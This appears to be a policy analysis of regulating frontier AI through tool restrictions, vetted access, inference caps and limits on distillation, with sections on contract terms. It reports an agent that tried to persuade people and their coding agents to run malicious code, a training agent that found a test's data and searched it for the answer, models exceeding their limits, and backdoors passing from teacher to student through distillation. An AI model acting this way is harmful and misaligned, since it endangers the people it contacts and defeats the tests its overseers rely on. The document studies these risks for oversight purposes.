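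OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Internet access was barred when the work resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A ban on one tool thus replaced the general pause, and most of the work could continue.

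OpenAI imposed the pause, chose the test for ending it and decided it had passed. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organizations had not verified the fixes. Under a permit, someone outside the company would have to check before work resumed.

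Monitoring tool use also takes a lot of compute. Since August 7, OpenAI has required monitoring for all inference with Astra that involves tools, not just for training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If that overhead counted towards an aggregate cap, a company already at its cap would have about a sixth less compute for everything else.

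### High-risk tools and the rules that cover them

Regulators already control many of the tools that would make a capable model dangerous, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Tool | Harm it makes possible | Nearest existing or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Deception of strangers, attacks on outside computers | AISI's internal rule that staff must justify access |
| Code execution on live systems | Failure of power, water or hospital services | Human oversight under the EU's AI Act for AI safety components in critical infrastructure |
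| Security-testing software | Break-ins and theft of data | Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to supply such software for use in an attack |
| Laboratory automation | Production of pathogens by people without laboratory skills | Proposals that remotely operated laboratories vet their customers |
| DNA ordering | Access to the genetic material of dangerous organisms | The US framework of 2024 on screening DNA orders |
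| Payments | Theft, fraud and purchases of other dangerous tools | EU rules on customer authentication |
| Control of weapons | Deaths and military escalation | The US–China statement of 2024 on nuclear weapons |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. It treats tool access as something that can increase a model's risk, so developers have to consider it when they assess and test their most capable models. The code suggests limiting some access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, but it doesn't list forbidden or allowed tools, and the developer decides which safeguards to use. The AI Act itself includes the tools a model can access among the criteria for deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, so tool access can affect which developers are covered.

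The payment rules are the most precise example of approval for each use. For most electronic payments, a customer in the EU must confirm their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the confirmation is tied to the exact amount and recipient. Banks may skip this step for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100 in total. A regulator could do the same for other tools by letting an agent take small actions alone and requiring approval once they add up. But the rules treat whoever holds the phone and the password as the customer, so an agent that controls both could approve its own payments.

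Under the American framework for synthetic DNA, institutions that receive federal research money are told to buy only from companies that screen both orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so it is an unreliable basis for other rules. Screening by suppliers still has an advantage for AI, because a supplier that checks every order does not need to know whether a person or a model placed it. Remotely operated laboratories, which carry out experiments that customers send over the internet, are a gap if they don't apply similar checks.

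In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and covers only that decision. A model could still analyse radar warnings or recommend targets, and a president with a few minutes to respond might depend heavily on its output. For other weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so what it requires depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

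### Hard examples

A code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, so it can imitate most other tools. Connected to the internet, it can do the work of a web browser, an email program or a payment service. Even in a sealed environment, a capable model can write its own security-testing software, so a permit that banned such software by name would achieve little. The regulator should instead define the tool by which networks and devices it can connect to and which passwords it holds. The permit would then treat an interpreter with no outside connections as a very powerful calculator, and one with a company's administrator password as control of the company's computers.

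A model with read-only access to the live web still sends messages out, because each page request goes to the site that hosts the page. The page may also contain instructions written to mislead an agent. A stored copy of the web avoids the outgoing messages but does not control what the model learns. OpenAI used a stored copy in the training run that it stopped in September, and the agent guessed which public test its question came from, found the test's data in the copy and searched it for the answer. A permit should therefore treat live access as a connection to the outside world, even if the model can only fetch pages, and treat a stored copy as a listed tool whose contents somebody has reviewed.

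A person who carries out a model's instructions by hand can function as a tool. A customer who reads an answer and acts on it does not, and no permit could sensibly forbid people to take advice. But if a company that is barred from connecting its model to a trading system hires someone to type in every order the model writes, that employee is a slower part of the scaffold. A workable test is whether the person understands the action and is free to refuse it. This test also shows when approval has become a formality, since someone who approves everything without reading it only adds delay.

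In AISI's most serious case, the agent tried to use people without their knowledge by sending files and messages meant to persuade them, or their coding agents, to run malicious code. No list of software tools would include the recipients, but restricting the agent's internet connection would have limited its contact with them, because it had no other way to reach them.

Tool restrictions are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can write a scaffold and connect any tools they like without applying for a permit. The model license could forbid certain tools, but the developer would be unlikely to detect a breach. The regulator can refuse to permit publication of the weights or regulate the tools directly. Regulating the tools is much better for models that people have already downloaded, because a DNA supplier or a bank can still refuse an order from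 a model that nobody controls. It does not help with ordinary internet access and code execution, which are available on almost every computer.

### Vetted access and its cost to defenders

OpenAI's Astra is the leading example of a model with functions reserved for vetted users. On September 1, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. This means that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model generally but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Access would later extend to Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of OpenAI's programme for approved security users. OpenAI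 had split the programme into Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

OpenAI reserved functions of the model itself, not a separate tool that it could disconnect. Users outside the programme can still give Astra a code interpreter, so OpenAI has to rely on refusals and filters to keep them from the reserved functions. A permit could state such a condition in one line, but the regulator would have to test the filters to know whether the holder was complying.

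The arrangement for GPT-6 Cyber is easier to enforce. OpenAI released this version of Astra in November for authorized security research, and reserves the whole model for customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as simulated attacks. By default, requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what each customer is authorized to do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports these details.

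A model can exceed its limits even when the customer has been vetted. In OpenAI's tests, which omitted the safety instructions used in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, 100,000 runs would still produce about 70 violations. A vetted security firm may therefore still need a list of the systems its agent is allowed to access.

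Restrictions like these also hinder people who protect software. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they may interrupt legitimate work, even some with no apparent connection to security. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point, since the limits don't bind those attackers. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. If they lag far behind, the restrictions still keep the strongest abilities from attackers.

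The usual reply is that defenders can get access by proving who they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's response team used them to help find six in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. The suppliers have published fixes for all ten. In a wider review with models from several companies, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows that vetted users can do useful work.

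It shows less about defenders outside large institutions. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial interest in which customers it chooses. A permit could require OpenAI to publish its criteria for access, answer applications within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal. These requirements would matter most to people like the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test, who may maintain widely used software without belonging to any organization that OpenAI would think to approach.

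Safety researchers need a separate exception that lets them test models with tools the permit doesn't allow, under stricter isolation and closer monitoring than the permit requires for ordinary users. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a test with fewer tools than attackers use could miss important abilities. If testers could use only the permitted tools, the regulator would not learn what the model could do with others.

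## Training on model outputs: what it is and what it transfers

Inference caps and tool restrictions apply only while a permitted model is running. Anyone who saves enough of its outputs can use them to train a second model that the permit does not cover. The case for banning this training depends on how much of the first model's ability the second one acquires.

### How a student learns from a teacher

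At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the form of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The mismatch at one point in the text is

D = Σᵥ T(v | c) × ln [T(v | c) ÷ S(v | c)]

Here c is the context, meaning the question and the answer so far. T(v | c) is the teacher's probability for token v in that context, S(v | c) is the student's probability for the same token, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σᵥ is the sum over every token v in the vocabulary. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the student's parameters in small steps to reduce the total of D over all positions in the text.

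Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, while the student gives each 50%. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. Training raises the student's probability for Canberra until D is close to zero.

Outsiders usually cannot do this. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not expose the necessary probabilities. The customer gets only text, so the student learns to make that text more likely. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, use the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

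L = − Σₜ ln S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the student's probability for that token given everything before it, and Σₜ means adding up over the whole answer. L is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer.

Both methods train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher, L equals D plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. But text carries less information than the probabilities. A developer with the probabilities learns from a single example that the teacher gives Sydney a 10% probability, while a developer with only text would need dozens of answers to estimate that figure.

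Hiding probabilities from customers weakens distillation but does not prevent it, because text alone still conveys a lot. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured how far students acquire a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the teacher. Training on text alone produced 77% of the effect of training on full probabilities in an experiment on Qwen models, and 49% in one on Llama models. Both effects were measured relative to students that had no teacher.

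### Reasoning traces and the student's own attempts

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. Traces make good training material because they show the student how to reach an answer, including how to notice a mistake and try another approach. Many companies now hide the traces or show customers only a summary, but Allouah and colleagues found that students gained some ability even from the summaries commercial models provide.

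A student trained only on the teacher's answers has no examples of how to continue after a mistake the teacher would not have made. Developers address this by having the student write its own attempt and the teacher supply its probabilities at every token of that attempt. Training then reduces D in the contexts that the student reaches. Engineers call this on-policy distillation, and call training on the teacher's own answers off-policy. A teacher that returns only text can do something similar by rewriting the student's attempt.

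Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes both methods as widely used in the year's leading models, along with self-distillation, in which a model is its own teacher. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B skipped every stage of reinforcement learning and instead got its reasoning ability from off-policy and on-policy distillation of the company's 235-billion-parameter model.

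### What DeepSeek's students gained

The best-documented case is the set of small models that DeepSeek released with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company assembled 804,745 training examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Roughly 600,000 involved reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. For each reasoning question, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Creating the data cost about $10,000 at chip rental prices.

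DeepSeek then trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The table compares three of these models with R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

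| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
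| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The most useful comparison is between the two models with 32 billion parameters. One reached 47% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other reached 73% after training on R1's answers. The three passes through those answers took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is less than a thousandth of R1's training compute, but it excludes the compute used to train the Qwen model originally, and without that training the examples would have been useless.

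No student matched R1 on any of the four tests. The shortfall grew as the students got smaller, and it varied by subject. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but got only about half of GPT-4o's score at programming. A regulator who looked only at its mathematics results would greatly overestimate its overall ability.

### How few examples can be enough

Much smaller datasets have worked too. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the model had most likely already learned the mathematics in its earlier training and learned from the traces to reason at length and check its work.

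Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran two experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, and press accounts tend to treat the experiments as one. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) selected about 5,000 answers that contained reflection and self-correction, translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, and trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages. All the examples were about mathematics, yet human experts' ratings of the model's answers to general questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set of 50 and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another.

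The model's scores on three factual tests fell by between 0.2 and 6.4 percentage points, partly because it had begun to produce fake search engine queries and made-up results. Its average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, with a larger drop, from 92% to 86.5%, on one of the three sets of questions.

The other experiment trained a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on tens of thousands of examples. The student solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview, but a difference of one problem means very little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the training answers came from o1-mini, not o1-preview, and that o1-mini solved 21.

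An older result seems to contradict these. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these students about as good as ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the students hardly closed the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its ability. The later students started from stronger base models and trained on long worked solutions instead of short answers, and DeepSeek also filtered out wrong answers. These differences probably explain most of the contradiction. The finding that imitation improves style without adding factual knowledge has held up well, since Huang and colleagues' student showed the same pattern.

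### Safeguards and hidden traits

Distillation may not transfer a teacher model's safeguards to its students. DeepSeek trained R1 further with reinforcement learning that used a safety score, based on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that DeepSeek documents no such training for the student models. The students may have learned some caution from R1's examples, but a regulator who had tested only R1's refusals would know little about the students' refusals.

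A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. When they trained a student on the numbers alone, it began to name cats as its favourite animal. If this effect were reliable, deleting a teacher's objectionable outputs would not make the rest safe to train on.

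Subliminal learning does not seem to be reliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 number lists at a time. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a Qwen model named wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

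Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. Whether or not it does, the student models picked up a preference from the numbers rather than a skill, so these experiments give a regulator some reason to test student models for odd behaviour but hardly any reason to ban distillation.

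### How much distillation contributes to leading models

Estimates for leading models are rough because their developers rarely publish their training data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could catch up by training on their models' answers. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced training compute by a factor of a hundred or more as measured by the mathematics benchmark MATH, but only several-fold as measured by GPQA. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces training compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

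Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated how much data two Chinese companies would have collected through the use of Claude that Anthropic attributed to them in February 2026. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, and far more than the 4 billion in DeepSeek's dataset. Interconnects still "wouldn't say it is a crucial factor", partly because another model's answers are hard to use well. Researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on them.

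The other reason for doubt is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which requires a model's own attempts and cannot use another model's answers in their place. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning and that the large gains come afterwards. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation. Preparing a model this way may still be worth a great deal, since DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on its own did little for its smallest base models.

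Governments and the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. I expect the industry's view is closer to the truth, but it remains a judgment, because none of these estimates comes from training the same leading model with and without a rival's answers and comparing the results.

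Sources also disagree on whether a student can surpass its teacher. Huang and colleagues thought it could not. A White House memorandum of April 2026 likewise held that models from unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that the memorandum's claim no longer consistently holds, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Interconnects mentions a period when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. A student can surpass its teacher because its developer removes the teacher's wrong answers, starts from a better base model or adds reinforcement learning. A regulator therefore can't assume that a student is safe because its teacher was.

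### Turning inference into training data

Distillation weakens inference caps because a developer can use a lot of compute once to get good answers, then train a model to give similar answers with less. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that developers can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in 5% of attempts, each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and a program can check the answers.

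1. The developer has the model attempt each of 10,000 problems until it succeeds. This takes 20 attempts per problem on average, or 2 billion tokens altogether.
2. The developer keeps the successful attempts, which contain 100 million tokens, and trains the model on them three times over. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so this costs as much as generating another 900 million tokens.
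3. Suppose the retrained model solves new problems of the same kind in 50% of attempts. It needs 2 attempts on average instead of 20, which saves 180,000 tokens per problem.

The developer breaks even after about 16,000 new problems. A per-task cap of 100,000 tokens would allow ten attempts. Under that cap, the original model would have a 40% chance of solving a problem and the retrained model a 99.9% chance, so the cap would no longer restrict much.

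The cap would not have prevented the data collection either, if each problem counted as a separate task. With ten attempts at each, the developer would still have solved about 4,000 of the 10,000 problems. Counting the whole collection as one task would prevent this, but only if the regulator knew why the developer was collecting the answers. An aggregate cap would hardly hinder the collection. Chips totalling just under the American threshold of 12 million TPP, running at 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, could at best process 3 million tokens per second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. At that rate, 2 billion tokens would take about 11 minutes.

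The jump from 5% to 50% is an assumption, and the real gain could be much smaller. If the 5% consists of problems the model solves every time, it would learn almost nothing new from the answers. Without a reliable way to check answers, the training data would be mostly mistakes.

A small student may also fail to learn from what the extra inference produced. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a scaffold that calls a model several times per problem. The scaffold's answers improved as it made more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear improvement. Longer training and different data mixtures did not close the gap, though a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

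A student trained on a reasoning model's outputs does not necessarily write less than that model. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and a student that imitates it learns to write at similar length. The student saves compute mainly because it is smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and the 7-billion-parameter student uses at most 7 billion, so a cap in FLOP would allow the student about five times as many tokens as R1, while a cap in tokens would allow both the same number.

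Even testing a model with many attempts per problem may not show how much training on another model's outputs would improve it. When DeepSeek took a majority vote over 64 of GPT-4o's attempts at each AIME problem, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, trained on R1's answers, scored 55.5% with single attempts. Other ways of using inference compute might have helped GPT-4o more, but a regulator who had tested the Qwen base model with 64 attempts per problem could easily have missed how much R1's answers would improve it.

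### Where training on outputs begins

Training on model outputs, narrowly defined, means training a new model to reproduce text or probabilities that another model generated. A wider definition would include any use of one model in training another. The table applies the narrow definition to the main borderline cases.

| Use of the existing model | What the new model's training receives | Covered by the narrow definition? |
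|---|---|---|
| Grading attempts | A score for each attempt | No |
| Writing practice tasks | Questions, perhaps with an answer key | No, unless the new model learns to write such questions or copies the key |
| Selecting data | A choice of which existing texts to keep | No |
| Rewriting data | New text | Yes |
| Writing training code | Software | No |
| Publishing answers that end up on the web | Answers mixed with human text | Yes, though the developer may not know |
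| Teaching a smaller model from the same company | Answers or probabilities | Yes |
| Teaching a model that later teaches another | Answers from the model in between | Only the direct teacher's outputs |

**Grading.** DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare some of the answers in its dataset with a reference solution and mark them correct or incorrect. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a worked solution runs to thousands of tokens. A grader with no reference solution contributes more, because its judgment decides what the new model learns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists grading among the uses of Claude that Anthropic objects to. DeepSeek also trained a reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. The narrow definition covers the reward model,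 since it learned to reproduce V3's preferences, but not R1, which learned from the reward model's scores. A permit that aims to limit the spread of capability should probably include grading wherever the grader supplies judgment the developer lacks.

**Practice tasks.** Anthropic also describes developers who use a model to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. The new model has to find the solutions itself, so it learns less from the model that wrote the tasks than it would from worked answers. A regulator could leave this unrestricted for most subjects. It would have more reason to restrict a large set of realistic network attack tasks with automatic scoring, because a developer needs good practice tasks to train a capable hacking model.

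Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign work in which a model reads a great deal of existing text to produce a little good training data. If the model only discards bad pages, the remaining text is still the work of its original authors, but if it rewrites pages, the new model learns from the first model's words. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite human solutions to make them longer and more detailed. The narrow definition covers this, even though people had solved the problems.

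**Code.** Many developers use AI to write software, including the software that trains models. A ban that covered such code would apply to a company whose engineer asked a permitted model to fix a bug. But code can also transfer ability directly. In the experiments in *Program Distillation* (2026), language models wrote programs to perform tasks, and these programs took the place of a student model. Programs from two stronger models scored 0.718 and 0.705, while programs from two weaker models scored 0.642 and 0.646. Ability passed from model to program without training a second language model, so neither definition covers it.

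**Text from the web.** DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into the base model for R1, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from these indirectly. Almost anyone who trains on recent web pages would breach a ban without exceptions. A ban limited to deliberate use would be fairer, though it would give developers a reason not to look closely at what they collect. Such a ban should at least cover a developer who downloads a dataset that someone else published as a collection of a model's answers.

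**A company's own models.** Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A company has no commercial reason to forbid itself this practice. Such distillation may be the most important case for a regulator, because the permit holder has the probabilities, full reasoning traces and computing power that outsiders lack. But a literal ban on training on model outputs would also forbid ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on about 5.3 million such attempts (10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step). The permit therefore has to specify whether the next version of the same model counts as another model.

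According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese company, of training on Claude's answers. If any of those answers went into Kimi K2.5, Inkling may have learned something from Claude without Thinking Machines ever querying Claude. If a ban covered only models trained directly on a protected model's outputs, a developer could avoid it by training an intermediate model on those outputs and then training the final model on the intermediate model's outputs. Extending the ban to every later model would bind companies that have no way of knowing where the abilities of the model they trained on came from.

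## Contract terms that forbid training on outputs

Developers have restricted training on their models' outputs by contract since at least 2023. Terms of service cover customers who use a model on the developer's computers, and model licenses cover people who download the parameters. The usual clause forbids using outputs to build competing models. Companies disagree about how far the ban should go, and some have dropped it.

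### Hosted services

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its March 2023 terms had almost the same wording. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid building competing products and helping anyone else to do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* have barred users from developing competing models since at least March 2024. Microsoft and xAI have similar clauses.

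| Text | Forbidden training | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | Competing models | No automated extraction of outputs |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Competing models | Allows some classifiers, and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | Competing products, and perhaps any model | No helping others |
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | Competing models | Anthropic can approve exceptions; no helping others |
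| Google, Gemini for developers (2025) | Competing models | No replicating any component of the service |
| Google, general terms (May 2024) | Any machine-learning model | |
| Microsoft, individuals (September 2023) | Any other AI service | Covers indirect use |
| Microsoft, cloud customers | Similar or competing products | Covers indirect use |
| xAI (2025) | Competing models | |

Google used to be stricter with developers. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to develop any machine-learning models. Mistral, a French company, removed its ban on competing models in December 2023 after developers complained.

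OpenAI's terms do not define "compete", and the word covers more as the company adds products. The business agreement in force since January 2026 covers ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. A company that began training a medical model on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 might therefore have become a competitor without changing what it was doing.

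OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 had two exceptions to the ban on training with outputs. A customer could use outputs to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as it did not distribute or sell the model, and could use them to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. The customer also had to stop its own users from training competing models.

OpenAI's business clause restricts what a customer does with outputs, while Anthropic's restricts accessing the service in order to build a competitor. The difference could matter in court. If a law firm used Claude for two years to draft letters, then decided to train a competing model on the saved drafts, the training would plainly breach a clause like OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's clause, the firm could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose.

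The consumer version is also unclear about whether all model training counts as competition. It bars users from developing competing products, "including" by training any AI model, which may mean that Anthropic regards all training as competition, or only that training is one way to compete. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* first says that customers may not train models without written permission, then says that they may train models that do not compete, such as tools for summarizing text or detecting sentiment. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets". A summarizing tool trained on Claude's summaries uses them as training targets, so the page appears to both allow and forbid such a tool.

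None of these clauses attaches to the outputs themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the customer whatever rights they have in an output. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that a customer can therefore publish outputs under a permissive license, and that people who download them may train competing models. Hartford has an interest in this conclusion, but he is probably right about people who never had an account. The customer who published the data is in a weaker position, particularly under Anthropic's ban on helping others.

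### Model licenses

Meta's licenses for Llama, its family of open-weight models, changed from a ban to a labelling rule.

| Version | Date | Rule on training other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | No use of outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | The same ban, with an exception for Llama 3 and its derivatives |
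| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Allowed, but the name of any model distributed must begin with "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | As in Llama 3.1 |

The Llama 2 ban was broader than OpenAI's because it applied to every other language model, whether or not the model competed with Meta's. Since Llama 3.1, developers may train on outputs, but the name of any resulting model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Not every developer has complied. DeepSeek trained two of its distilled R1 models from Llama base models and gave them names that begin with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama".

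Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) take a third approach, allowing distillation but extending the license to the student model. A "Model Derivative" includes any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Anyone who distributes such a model must impose Google's list of prohibited uses on the recipients, who must impose it on theirs. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the developer must delete both the student and Gemma. The outputs are not derivatives, so people can publish them without passing on any terms.

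These terms now cover only older models, because Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026 (Seroter, 2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license with no restriction on use. Google chose it partly because developers already understand it well, according to *Gemma 4* (Google, 2026).

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT license and stated expressly that people may distil R1 to train other models. Its earlier license for V3 had treated distilled models as derivatives subject to its use restrictions, much as Google did with Gemma. DeepSeek dropped the earlier license when it updated V3 in March 2025.

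A permissive license also undermines any restriction on the hosted version of the same model. A developer who wants training data from Gemma 4 can run it on rented chips without accepting the hosted service's terms. Contractual bans therefore matter mainly for models whose developers keep the parameters private, which include most of the strongest ones.

### Breach of contract

The leading study of whether such terms are enforceable is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford. They found that people routinely violated the terms, and that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. They think developers had good reason not to sue, because most of the available legal claims are weak.

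Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepted by clicking a button, and a distiller who opened an account accepted them that way, even if it used a false name. The harder questions are what remedy a court would grant and whom the claim can reach.

Anthropic's business terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception is for claims by third parties. If a customer spent $200,000 on Claude and used the answers to build a rival worth $50 million, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 under the contract as written. California law, which governs the agreement for most customers outside Europe, may not enforce these limits in full. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit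 damages for wilful injury, but left such limits in place for a pure breach of contract.

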